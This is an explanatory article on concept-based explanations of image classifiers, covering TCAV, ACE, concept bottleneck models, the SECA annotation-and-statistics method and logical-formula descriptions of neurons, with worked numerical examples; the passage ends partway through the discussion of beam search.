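# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers: combinations of concepts, missing concepts and levels of detail

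## What a concept-based explanation says about an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "ambulance" or "moving van". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and people can't tell directly from a network's millions of learned numbers why a picture got its label. A concept-based explanation describes how the classifier's output depends on concepts, which are visual properties or things that people can name, such as "wheel", "blue" or "striped". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines such explanations as relating a model's outputs to internal representations that encode concepts. Other researchers also apply the term to methods that record which nameable things appear in the pictures and how the labels vary with them.

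People want these explanations because a classifier can be right for a bad reason. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known case from skin-cancer detection. In the training photographs, band-aids appeared mostly beside harmless lesions, and networks learned to treat a band-aid as a sign that the lesion was harmless. An explanation that listed the band-aid would expose this problem, which can't be found by measuring accuracy on more photographs of the same kind.

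### From pixels to a class

A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The network processes them in a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a layer consists of many small filters that slide over the grid and give a high value wherever a learned pattern appears. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours. Later filters build on those responses and can respond to something like a wheel or a face. The final layers compute one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. One can split the network at any layer into a part that turns the picture into activations and a part that turns activations into a label, and many of the methods below use such a split.

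In this literature, a neuron is one unit or channel of a layer, and its activation varies with the image. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Its training labels included scene names such as "hangar" and "runway", but none for airplanes. One of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer nevertheless responded to airplanes, and a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Such neurons can also affect which label the network chooses. The four neurons most important to "ski resort" responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers set those four neurons' activations to zero, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other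 scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%.

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers need a probing dataset, which is a collection of pictures whose content they already know. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used one with labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours, and named neurons by comparing their activations with those labels. The explanation can include only concepts that someone has labelled in the dataset.

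Neurons often don't match concepts one to one, since several neurons may respond to the same thing and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore represent a concept as a direction, called a concept vector, in the space of a layer's activations. If the layer has 512 neurons, a picture's activations are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. Pictures that show stripes lie further along the "striped" direction than pictures that don't.

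### The ambulance example

A saliency map, the older and more familiar kind of explanation, marks the pixels that most affected a prediction for one image. A common method calculates, for each pixel, how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) points out that such maps show where the important pixels are but not what the classifier detected there.

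*What do You Mean?* (Balayn, Soilis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with a classifier that separates ambulances from moving vans. If the map for an ambulance marks a patch on its side that contains an orange cross, the classifier may rely on crosses of any colour, on orange crosses only, or on the colour orange wherever it occurs. The map could mark the same patch in all three cases, but a classifier that relies on orange alone is liable to call an orange moving van an ambulance.

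People struggle to interpret saliency maps even when choosing between only two candidates. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures with captions written into them, such as "cab" under a cab. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to determine whether each network relied on the object or the caption. When they showed saliency maps to 50 people, the participants identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Participants were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered two mapping techniques of that period, so its results may not apply to every later one, but the ambiguity in the ambulance patch does not depend on the technique.

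An auditor of the ambulance classifier would want to know whether it relies on the presence of a concept such as the cross, or of the blue sky behind the vehicle. The auditor would also want to know whether the cross and the flashing light count only when they occur together, and whether the lack of a light pushes the label towards "van". Another question is whether the decision depends on the overall shape of the vehicle or on finer details, such as the sign on its bodywork. This is a question of the level of detail, or granularity, which is how finely the concepts divide the image, from whole object to part to attribute of a part.

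Balayn and colleagues write such questions with the logical operators AND, OR and NOT. "A AND B" holds for a picture that shows both concepts, "A OR B" for a picture that shows at least one, and "NOT A" for a picture that lacks A. Four imaginary photographs cover all the cases for two concepts:

| Photograph | stripe | light | stripe AND light | stripe OR light | NOT light | stripe AND NOT light |
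|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance with a striped side and a flashing light | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Removal van with a painted stripe | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain ambulance with a flashing light | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Plain white van | no | no | no | no | yes | no |

An explanation that joins concepts in this way is called a compositional explanation. "NOT light" holds for almost every photograph, so the absence of a concept is usually informative only when combined with another concept or when distinguishing among a small set of classes.

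Balayn and colleagues had annotators name the concepts shown in the salient pixels, meaning those that affected the prediction, and measured how strongly each concept was associated with each predicted class on a scale from 0 to 1. In a real classifier of ambulances and vans, "stripe" had the strongest association of any concept, at 0.50, and was usually associated with "ambulance". But "stripe AND NOT light" was associated with "van", at 0.44. A reader who knew only about the stripe association would predict the wrong label for the second photograph in the table. "NOT light" means that annotators found no light among the salient pixels, though there could be one elsewhere in the photograph. Because the figures are associations, they don't show whether anything inside the network responds to a missing light.

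Explanations also differ in what they explain. "This photograph got the label 'ambulance' because of its cross" explains one prediction and is often called a local explanation. "Photographs with a cross and a light tend to get the label 'ambulance'" explains a class and counts as global. "This neuron responds to airplanes" explains a neuron. These kinds of explanation are easy to confuse. A rule that holds for most ambulances may fail for a particular photograph, and a neuron can respond reliably to airplanes while having little effect on any label.

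### TCAV: testing a concept that the user supplies

Balayn and colleagues distinguish two situations in which people want an explanation. In validation, a developer or auditor wants to check a precise hypothesis. In exploration, they don't have a hypothesis yet and want to learn what the classifier relies on. TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), which Kim and colleagues built mainly for validation, explains a class.

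The user chooses a concept, say "striped", and collects photographs that show it, along with a set of random photographs. The network processes all of them up to a chosen layer, and a linear classifier learns a flat boundary between the activations of the striped photographs and those of the random ones. The concept vector *v* is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. Thirty pictures per concept from an image search were enough for TCAV to identify "arms" as an important concept for the class "dumbbell".

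The next step measures whether the class depends on that direction. For each zebra photograph *x*, TCAV computes

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

Here a(x) is the photograph's activations at the chosen layer. The rest of the network, h, turns those activations into a zebra score, and ∇h is the gradient of that score. S(x) is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move a tiny step in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. If S(x) is positive for 90 out of 100 zebras, the score is 0.9, whether the effects are large or small.

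Even a random set of photographs yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. On two networks widely used at the time, TCAV linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras, and the concept "female" to aprons.

Later work has shown that these scores can mislead. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) generated artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes so that they knew which concepts defined each class. In one version, only triangles could be red. The network recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it was probably not relying on red. Red still got a high TCAV score for "striped triangles" because the vector for red overlapped with the vector for triangle. The red vector also pointed away from blue and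 green, so it represented "red, not blue and not green". A test of one concept can therefore measure a combination of concepts that the user did not intend to test. Results can also differ between layers. In one of their networks, the shape "cross" had a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Such reversals were uncommon, but they are a good reason to test several layers.

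TCAV has no operator for combining concepts. To test "cross AND NOT sky", the user has to find example photographs that each show a cross and no sky. Balayn and colleagues say that each concept usually requires 50 to 150 images, and that collecting them for a combination is sometimes infeasible.

Testing concepts separately and then combining their scores does not show how a classifier combines the concepts, as a toy example illustrates. Let *s* be 1 if a picture shows a stripe and 0 otherwise, let *l* be the same for a light, and let the label be "ambulance" whenever *s* + *l* − *b* is above zero. The classifier requires both concepts (stripe AND light) when *b* = 1.5, but only at least one (stripe OR light) when *b* = 0.5. A small step towards either concept raises *s* + *l* − *b* by the same amount in both versions. Both concepts therefore get a TCAV score of 1 in both classifiers, so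 the scores cannot be used to tell whether the rule is AND or OR.

### ACE: clustering image segments into candidate concepts

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) proposed ACE ("automated concept-based explanation"), which produces candidate concepts automatically and so can be used for exploration.

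ACE starts from a set of photographs of one class, 50 in the paper's experiments. It segments each photograph three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, so that large pieces can hold whole objects and small ones textures or colours. It then enlarges every piece to the network's normal input size and runs it through the network. To group pieces with similar activations, ACE uses k-means, which assigns each piece to the nearest of a set number of cluster centres (25 here). ACE keeps the 40 pieces closest to each centre and drops clusters whose pieces come from only a few photographs. Each remaining cluster counts as a concept and gets a TCAV score.

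For police vans, the tyres and the police logo came out as important, but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training photographs they checked, so the network had learned a real pattern in its data, though not the one a person would name first.

The clusters look coherent to people. Thirty participants picked the odd one out among six segments with 99% accuracy. Participants agreed less on what to call the clusters. When they had to name one, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym of it. This matters because ACE returns groups of image pieces and leaves the reader to name them. When Balayn and colleagues ran it on a fish classifier, one cluster contained grey water, a grey shark fin and a grey shark belly, which could mean "grey", "shark" or both. Saliency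 maps have much the same ambiguity about which property is meant. ACE can also split what a person would keep together. Ghorbani and colleagues report that it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea surfaces as separate concepts with similar scores.

ACE cannot represent combinations of concepts because it groups pieces of images with k-means, which puts each piece into exactly one cluster. A piece that is both orange and cross-shaped, for example, has to go into a single cluster. Fel and colleagues point out that a representation restricted to one concept cannot capture a composition of several. ACE also cannot combine concepts that lie apart in the picture, because a tyre and a flashing light would have to be side by side to fall within one segment. Nor can it represent a missing concept, such as an absent light, because no piece of the photograph shows it.

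### Classifiers that predict concepts first

TCAV and ACE explain a classifier after it has been trained. A concept bottleneck model instead has concepts built in. It first predicts named concepts from the image, then computes the class from those predictions alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to grade arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes such as wing colour. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that value and get a new grade. The best bottleneck model did slightly better than an ordinary network on the x-rays but somewhat worse on the birds, with an error rate of 19.9% against 17.5%.

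*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) distinguishes hard and soft versions. A hard model passes on a yes or no for each concept, so its final step receives only the values in the "stripe" and "light" columns of the table above. A soft model passes on probabilities, which can carry extra information about the class, a problem called leakage. The model may then name the right concepts while its decision depends partly on other information. Hard models avoid this but are often less accurate. Both versions normally need concept labels for every training image, which are expensive, although some newer variants do not.

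Standard bottleneck models also treat concepts as independent of one another once the image is given. Birds with a black crown usually have a black throat, but if a user corrects "black crown" from no to yes, the model's prediction for the throat doesn't change. Park's model learns typical combinations of concepts, so correcting one concept changes its predictions for the others. It identified 72.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.3% for a standard hard model.

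## Finding combinations in a table of annotated images

SECA ("semantic concept extraction and analysis"), Balayn and colleagues' method, produces a row of concept values for each photograph, much like a concept bottleneck model does. However, the photographs have been labelled by an ordinary, already trained classifier, and people supply the concept values. Once a few hundred rows exist, any combination of concepts can be calculated as another column, so a question about "stripe AND NOT light" needs no new example photographs. *Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)*, a master's thesis by Soilis (2020), described an earlier version of the method and tested its settings in more detail.

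### From saliency maps to a table

SECA starts from a random sample of photographs and the labels the classifier gave them. For each photograph, it computes a saliency map with SmoothGrad, which adds a little random noise to each of several copies of the picture (ten in these experiments) and averages the resulting maps. Pixels that stand out only by accident tend to fade in the average.

Annotators see the photograph beside a copy with the map laid over it. They draw a box around each highlighted area and type one word for the thing it shows, such as "cross", and further words for its attributes, such as "orange". In Soilis's version, they don't learn which class the classifier predicted, because knowing this might lead them to look only for that class's typical features.

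Since annotators type freely, one may write "belly" where another writes "stomach". SECA corrects the spelling and turns each word into a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words with related meanings. It groups these lists with k-means, the clustering method that ACE applies to image pieces, and replaces every word in a group with the word nearest the group's centre. Most groups made sense, but the embedding of a single word doesn't reflect its context, so a lobster's antenna was grouped with network equipment, and "hand", "fingers" and "thumb" became one concept.

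The result is a table with one row per photograph and one column per concept. A 1 means that an annotator marked the concept in a highlighted area. An orange cross puts a 1 in three columns, "cross", "orange" and "orange cross", which SECA uses to try to separate the three readings of the highlighted patch on the ambulance. If the sample also contains crosses of other colours and orange things without crosses, the columns differ, and one can compare how closely each follows the label. If every cross is orange and nothing else is, the columns are identical and no statistic can distinguish them.

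Annotators can also unintentionally name details that the saliency map doesn't show the network using. One classifier in these experiments labels pedestrians in street photographs as male or female. Soilis noticed that the map often highlighted only part of a person's hair. The annotators wrote "long hair" or "short hair", but he could not tell whether the network responded to the length at all.

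### Scoring a concept

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 150 photographs "ambulance" and 150 "van", and annotators mark a stripe in 90 of the "ambulance" photographs and 15 of the "van" photographs.

| Predicted label | Stripe marked | Stripe not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Van | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 105 | 195 | 300 |

If stripes had nothing to do with the label, the 105 photographs with a marked stripe would split about evenly, 52.5 to each label, and the other 195 would split into 97.5 and 97.5. Each of the four counts differs from its expected value by 37.5. The chi-square statistic squares these differences, divides each by the expected count and adds them up:

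χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 2 × 37.5²/52.5 + 2 × 37.5²/97.5 ≈ 82.4

With two labels, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, and SECA keeps only concepts that pass this test. Because χ² grows with the number of photographs, SECA converts it into Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one:

V = √(χ² / (N × min(r − 1, c − 1))) = √(82.4 / 300) ≈ 0.52

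Here N is the number of photographs, r the number of labels and c the number of values a concept can take. A yes/no column has two values, so the minimum is always 1.

V has no sign, so one has to check the counts to see which label a concept goes with. If annotators had marked the stripe in 15 ambulances and 90 vans, V would still be 0.52.

Balayn and colleagues report only concepts with a V of at least 0.2. With 300 photographs and two labels, anything above about 0.11 passes the chi-square test, but the method runs so many tests that it needs a much stricter cut-off. For the pedestrian classifier, Soilis counted 1,265 concepts and combinations to test, and 3,932 once he allowed NOT. If none of the 3,932 had a real connection with the label, roughly 197 would still pass at the 5% level, but only about two would reach a V of 0.2.

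### What NOT adds, and what a zero means

A column for "NOT stripe" adds no information by itself. It swaps the 0s and 1s of the "stripe" column, so the four counts trade places and V stays at 0.52, now with "van" as the associated label. The same thing happens in real output. When Balayn and colleagues stamped dates and times on photographs as a test, "hour" and "NOT hour" both scored 0.93.

NOT becomes useful inside a conjunction. Suppose 80 of the 90 striped ambulances in the invented table also have a marked light, and none of the striped vans do. "Stripe AND light" then occurs in 80 ambulances and no vans, which gives a V of 0.60. "Stripe AND NOT light" occurs in 10 ambulances and 15 vans, and its V of 0.06 is indistinguishable from chance. So a stripe is associated with "ambulance" only when the image also has a light, which the score for "stripe" alone would not show.

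SECA can find such combinations automatically. It first tests single concepts, then adds a NOT column for each significant one and an AND column for each pair of significant ones, and tests again. This saves time, but it can miss a combination whose parts look irrelevant on their own. For example, half the ambulances might have both a stripe and a light and the other half neither, while half the vans have only a stripe and the other half only a light. Each concept would then be equally common under both labels and score 0, although "stripe AND light" would score 0.58. A user who suspects such a rule can query it directly, since SECA accepts any combination of existing columns.

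Soilis found that many of the extra NOT combinations, such as "NOT hair AND NOT road", were uninformative, and he recommends using the operator only where a concept's absence matters. Another reason for caution is that a 0 in the table, like "NOT light" in the ambulance example, means only that nobody marked the concept in a highlighted area. Annotators may also overlook a concept or use another word for it.

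His vehicle data suggest that a concept marked 0 is often present in the photograph. Annotators marked a tyre in 64% of the ambulances and 61% of the vans. Most photographs of road vehicles show tyres, so many of the remaining zeros probably belong to pictures with a visible tyre, and "NOT tyre" then mostly describes the saliency map rather than the photograph.

### Longer rules and decision trees

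For combinations of three or more concepts, SECA uses association rule mining, which retailers use to discover what customers buy together. The algorithm, Apriori, starts with concepts that are common enough and builds larger combinations from them step by step. It can skip any combination with a rare part, because a combination is never more common than its parts.

A rule such as "stripe → ambulance" has a support, the share of photographs in which both sides hold (90 of 300 in the invented table, or 0.30), and a confidence, the share of striped photographs with that label (90 of 105, or 0.86). SECA ranks rules by lift, which is the confidence divided by the label's share of all photographs. This rule has a lift of 0.86/0.5, or 1.71, and a lift of 1 means no association. Unlike V, lift differs between a concept and its absence. The rule "NOT stripe → van" has a lift of only 1.38.

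Lift ignores how often a rule applies, so a dent marked in three ambulances and no vans would get a lift of 2, the highest possible with two equally common labels, and would outrank the stripe. Soilis had this problem with a classifier of lobsters, great white sharks and tench (a freshwater fish), where the top 20 rules all had the same lift, 3.19. One of them, the body of the tench, applied to about a quarter of the photographs, and another, "head AND fingers", to a tenth. When he dropped rules with a support below 0.2, nine of the ten rules with the highest lift matched the concepts with the highest V.

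Longer rules are not always better. Balayn and colleagues give the example that a white vehicle side, a black tyre and an orange stripe together indicate an ambulance. In Soilis's results, that rule had a lift of 1.73, while a rule with only the orange stripe had a lift of 1.82, so the two extra conditions made the rule slightly less accurate.

SECA can also fit a decision tree, which splits the photographs at each step by whether they have the concept that best separates the labels. For the pedestrian classifier, the tree started with "long" (almost always describing hair), which had an importance of 0.275, against 0.058 for the next concept. Further down, it produced the rule "NOT long AND NOT ear AND NOT background AND NOT black AND NOT road", which identified males with 96% accuracy but covered 25 of the 300 photographs. With "road" instead of "NOT road" as the last condition, the rule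 covered four photographs, which the tree classed as female.

This tree is not enough to conclude that roads make the classifier predict "woman". The table had 78 concepts for 300 photographs, and with that many columns, one will nearly always happen to divide a small group remaining in the tree. Balayn and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the tree fits accidents of the sample, and they advise reading only its first levels and its most accurate branches when there are few photographs.

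### The vehicle and fish classifiers

The main comparison with ACE used Inception-V3, a convolutional network from the mid-2010s. One version was trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The researchers also trained the network further on either the vehicle classes or the fish classes alone, expecting it to pick up on backgrounds, since the training photographs show sharks in the sea, tench in anglers' hands and lobsters on plates.

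| Classifier | Some of SECA's concepts (V) | Some of ACE's concepts (TCAV score) |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, 1,000-class network | stripe (0.50), stripe AND window (0.50), stripe AND side of vehicle (0.46), orange (0.38) | black bumper (1.0), black or grey tyre (1.0), orange or red (1.0), black chassis (0.69) |
| Vehicles, further training | light (0.61), blue light (0.53), cross (0.39), road (0.32) | black wheel or back (1.0), letters (0.98), black chassis (0.98), white back (0.91) |
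| Fish, 1,000-class network | lobster claw (0.90), tench body (0.86), shark body (0.82), water (0.60) | orange lobster (1.0), grey-blue water or shark body (1.0), white dish (0.86) |
| Fish, further training | tench body (0.90), lobster claw (0.83), water (0.70), face (0.65), grass (0.58) | white or light grey (0.99), white or beige (0.90) |

SECA's lists are easier to act on than ACE's. A developer who reads "grass" can look for tench photographs without grass, whereas ACE's "white or beige" could refer to a plate, a hand or a face. The researchers used "or" in the ACE column because they had to name clusters that mixed several things.

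In SECA's lists, "stripe AND window" scores the same as "stripe", and "stripe AND side of vehicle" scores lower. Windows and vehicle sides are in most of these pictures, so these pairs get their score from the stripe. An AND in the output therefore shows that the classifier needs both concepts only if the pair scores clearly higher than either concept alone, as "stripe AND light" does in the invented example.

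Balayn and colleagues put more emphasis on two rules for vans. The first links "stripe AND NOT light" to "van" and scores 0.44. The second links vehicles with neither a stripe nor a light to "van" and scores 0.47. That score is plausible, but the second rule adds little because "NOT stripe" alone scores 0.50.

The 0.44 would be much more interesting, but its direction is doubtful. With 150 photographs for each label, as before, at least 49 vans would need a stripe without a light to reach 0.44 on the van side, even if no ambulance had one. For "stripe" to score 0.50 on the ambulance side as well, about 123 ambulances would need a stripe, all of them with a light. "Stripe AND light" would then score about 0.83, yet nothing in the published ranking, which includes pairs, scores above 0.50. The figures fit together far better if the striped vehicles without a marked light were mostly ambulances.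 The measure has no sign, so the direction would be easy to get wrong. The clearest combinations in SECA's results come from the planted dates and city names, where the researchers deliberately made some single concepts uninformative.

The comparison is also a little unfair to ACE. As Soilis points out, SECA identifies what separates an ambulance from a moving van, while ACE identifies what raises the ambulance score in a network with 1,000 classes. Black had a TCAV score of 1.0 for ambulances but a V of only 0.09, because annotators marked it in 83% of the ambulances and 75% of the vans. Black parts may well help the network distinguish ambulances from unrelated classes such as lobsters. A low TCAV score is also informative. For vans, ACE returned orange or red letters with a score of 0.01, so the concept counted against "van" in nearly every case. This result and the score of 1.0 for "orange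 or red" in ambulances agree with SECA's finding about orange stripes.

For the fish, SECA did detect a change after the further training, as grass, trees and the angler's face joined the list of important concepts. According to the paper's text, the background concepts were not relevant before, but its table lists water at 0.60 and "white plate" at 0.31 for the original network. ACE had also found the white dish for that network. So the further training probably strengthened an existing reliance on backgrounds, at least for sharks and lobsters.

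SECA also detected smaller differences between networks. When Soilis replaced Inception-V3 with VGG16, an older design that was less accurate on the fish (81% against 88%), seven of the ten highest-ranked concepts stayed the same but their order changed. It is harder to tell whether such differences come from the networks or the annotators, because he used only one annotator per task.

### How many photographs, and whose labels

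To find out how many photographs SECA needs, Balayn and colleagues annotated 800 per task. They treated SECA's output on 400 of them as the reference, ran SECA on samples of 20 to 400 from the rest, and repeated this ten times. Recall is the share of the reference concepts that SECA also finds in a sample, and precision is the share of the concepts found in the sample that are in the reference.

A hundred photographs were enough to recover the concepts with a V above 0.4. With 200, recall was at least 0.9 for concepts with a V above 0.2, and with 300 it was close to 1. For the fish, precision fell from 0.93 to 0.90 between 200 and 300 photographs because larger samples brought in more weak concepts, nearly all with a V below 0.2. The average error in V fell from 0.2 with 20 photographs to 0.026 with 300. The recommended sample is 200 to 300 photographs, depending on how much the weaker concepts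 matter.

These figures measure whether SECA gives the same results each time. If the saliency maps consistently leave out something the classifier relies on, a reference built from 400 of them will leave it out too. The tasks also had only two or three classes, and Soilis expects that tens or hundreds of classes would require many more annotations.

Annotating the images for a small task takes little time. He reports that 300 photographs took three to five hours. At the time, testing one concept for one class with TCAV took about two hours of computing on ordinary hardware, plus the time to collect examples.

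The researchers annotated the images for the main results themselves, and they knew which biases they hoped to find. They therefore also hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compared the two sets of labels on the fish classifier with the background bias. Three workers labelled each batch of ten images, taking 28 minutes each on average. At that rate, 300 images would require about 42 hours of work in total.

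With the crowd's labels, SECA found the main background concepts, including water, grass, trees and plates. But precision was only 0.48 and recall 0.61 when measured against the trained annotators at the finest level of detail, and V differed by 0.18 on average. Balayn and colleagues argue that these numbers understate how well the crowd did, because their automatic matching of the two vocabularies often failed. For example, workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid" for what the researchers called "shellfish" and "sauce". Workers were sometimes more precise, distinguishing the shark's dorsal fin from its caudal (tail) fin where the researchers had only "fin".

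That explanation is believable for precision and recall, and coarser labels did raise recall, up to 1.0 at the coarsest level. But the researchers give no figures for a comparison matched by hand, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain. Splitting one concept among several words is also a problem for the user, because each word gets a lower V and some may drop below the cut-off. The average error of 0.18 is nearly as large as the cut-off.

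### Automating the labels

In 2021, Balayn and colleagues judged that software could not yet replace the annotators. They tried a segmentation model, which divides an image into regions and labels each one. It outlined an ambulance as a single region and labeled it a bus, without labeling the stripes or lights. Later methods automate at least part of the annotation.

*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) names image regions using a segmentation model with 133 possible labels. The method edits a named region and counts how often the edit changes the predicted class. This count measures an effect on the classifier, whereas V measures only how often a concept and a label occur together.

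Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, stayed closer to SECA. They used a segmentation model that can search for anything a user names, and averaged the saliency map over each region it found. In one experiment they trained networks to tell horses from zebras after adding a watermark to some zebra photographs. The watermark stood out in their tables once about 15% of the zebras had one, while accuracy on test photographs stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25%. ChatGPT proposed twelve regions for each class, but the researchers still edited the list and, for this experiment, added "watermark" themselves, which a developer who didn't suspect a watermark might not have done.

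Averaging the map preserves how strongly it highlights a region, which a yes/no table discards. Soilis had tested something similar by averaging the map within each annotator's box, which could change the result. For example, annotators marked "window AND side of vehicle" in 61% of the ambulances and 31% of the vans, for a V of 0.29, but the highlighting was stronger in the vans. After averaging, the two differences cancelled out and the combination was no longer significant.

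Other methods use vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. *CE-FAM* (2025) adds a branch to the classifier and trains that branch to imitate a vision-language model. The method can then identify concepts, their regions and their contributions to the class score without an annotated dataset. *ConEx* (2026) uses a vision-language model to find concepts for each class, then multiplies a measure of where a concept is present by a measure of which pixels matter to the classifier.

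*Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably four open models could name what was in a box drawn on a picture, given a list of possible names. This is close to what SECA's annotators do. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, correctly named 88.6% of whole objects in one collection but only 51.1% of their parts. In another collection, with about 3,000 possible labels, it correctly named 26.6% of objects and 43.7% of parts. Weak performance on parts is a problem for SECA because many of its most useful concepts, such as the lobster's claw, are parts, though larger and newer models may well do better.

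The kind of labelling error matters as much as the number of errors. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) estimated that multimodal models label whole pictures for about a thousandth of what people cost, at 50% to 80% of human quality, and do worst on uncommon or ambiguous categories. When they asked a model to pick everything in a picture from a list, it found 94% of the true labels, but only 68% of its answers were right. They suspect that it added objects that usually occur with others in the picture, such as a bus in a street scene. Asking about one object at a time raised the share of right answers to 77%, but the model then missed more small or partly hidden objects. When the model first listed candidates and then checked each one, using clearer category names, 85% of its answers were right and it found 87% of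 the true labels.

In a table like SECA's, if the model labels a bus that isn't in the image because the scene looks like a street, it creates a false co-occurrence, which can make an AND column look important. If the model misses a truck, the table records a 0, and every NOT column that includes trucks treats the truck as absent.

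## Describing a neuron with a logical formula

SECA relates combinations of concepts to a classifier's labels. Other methods describe a single neuron's activations by combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They search for a formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", that picks out the parts of pictures where the neuron is most active. They need no new annotations for each classifier, because they use a probing dataset in which people have already outlined the concepts.

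### Matching a neuron with a single concept

Network Dissection, the starting point for these methods, uses a probing dataset called Broden. A pixel in Broden can have several labels at once, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Each pixel has one of eleven colour names, and scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture.

For each picture, a neuron in a convolutional layer produces a coarse grid of activations, with one value for each position of its filter. Bau and colleagues enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and convert it into a mask of ones and zeros. They set a separate threshold for each neuron, so that only the top 0.5% of its activations over the whole dataset exceed it. The neuron "fires" wherever its mask has a one. Each concept also has a mask, with a one at every pixel that carries its label. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two masks:

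IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|

Here N is the set of pixels where the neuron fires and C is the set of pixels that show the concept, both taken over the whole dataset. The neuron gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

That cut-off seems low on a scale that runs to 1, but the example neurons on the project page of Bau and colleagues score only between 0.087 and 0.293. Scores are low partly because the activation threshold lets a neuron fire at only 0.5% of the pixels, while a concept may cover many more. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and the neuron fires only inside it, the IoU is still 0.5/5, or 0.10.

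To check the names, Bau and colleagues considered only neurons that people could interpret. They showed paid raters 15 pictures per neuron, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names that people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that early filters respond to.

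The researchers also tested whether single neurons are worth naming. They applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of one layer, which replaced each neuron's value with a weighted mixture of all 256 original values. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can still give every picture the same label. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In that network, single neurons matched nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures did.

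### Building a formula one concept at a time

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the threshold and the IoU but replaced the single concept with a logical formula. They examined the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and used 1,105 concepts from Broden.

The operators work on each pixel separately, so their meaning is slightly different from in SECA. "Table AND dining room" picks out the table pixels in pictures of dining rooms, because the scene label covers every pixel. "Water AND NOT blue" picks out water of other colours. But a pixel on a stripe is rarely also on a light, so "stripe AND light" would match almost nothing, and "stripe AND NOT light" would match nearly the same pixels as "stripe". Such a formula therefore can't express that a striped van has no light anywhere on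 it. Absence is informative only for labels that can share a pixel with the other concept, mainly colours, scenes, and parts within objects.

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the best few, which form the beam. It then joins each formula in the beam to every other concept with each operator, scores the results and again keeps the best few. It repeats this until the formulas reach the maximum length.

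A six-pixel example shows that beam search can miss the best formula. The masks for the neuron and the three concepts come from an illustration in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026).

| Mask | Pixels 1 to 6 | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | |
| A | 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 2/5 |
| B | 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 2/4 |
| C | 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 2/5 |
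| A AND B | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 2/3 |
| A OR C | 1 1 1 0 1 1 | 3/5 |
| C AND NOT A | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1/3 |
| (C AND NOT A) OR B | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 3/4 |

The best formula with two concepts is A AND B. It covers two of the three pixels where the neuron fires and no others, for an IoU of 2/3. A beam of width two keeps this formula and A OR C, which scores 3/5. Adding the remaining concept to either formula never gives an IoU above 2/3, so the search returns A AND B.

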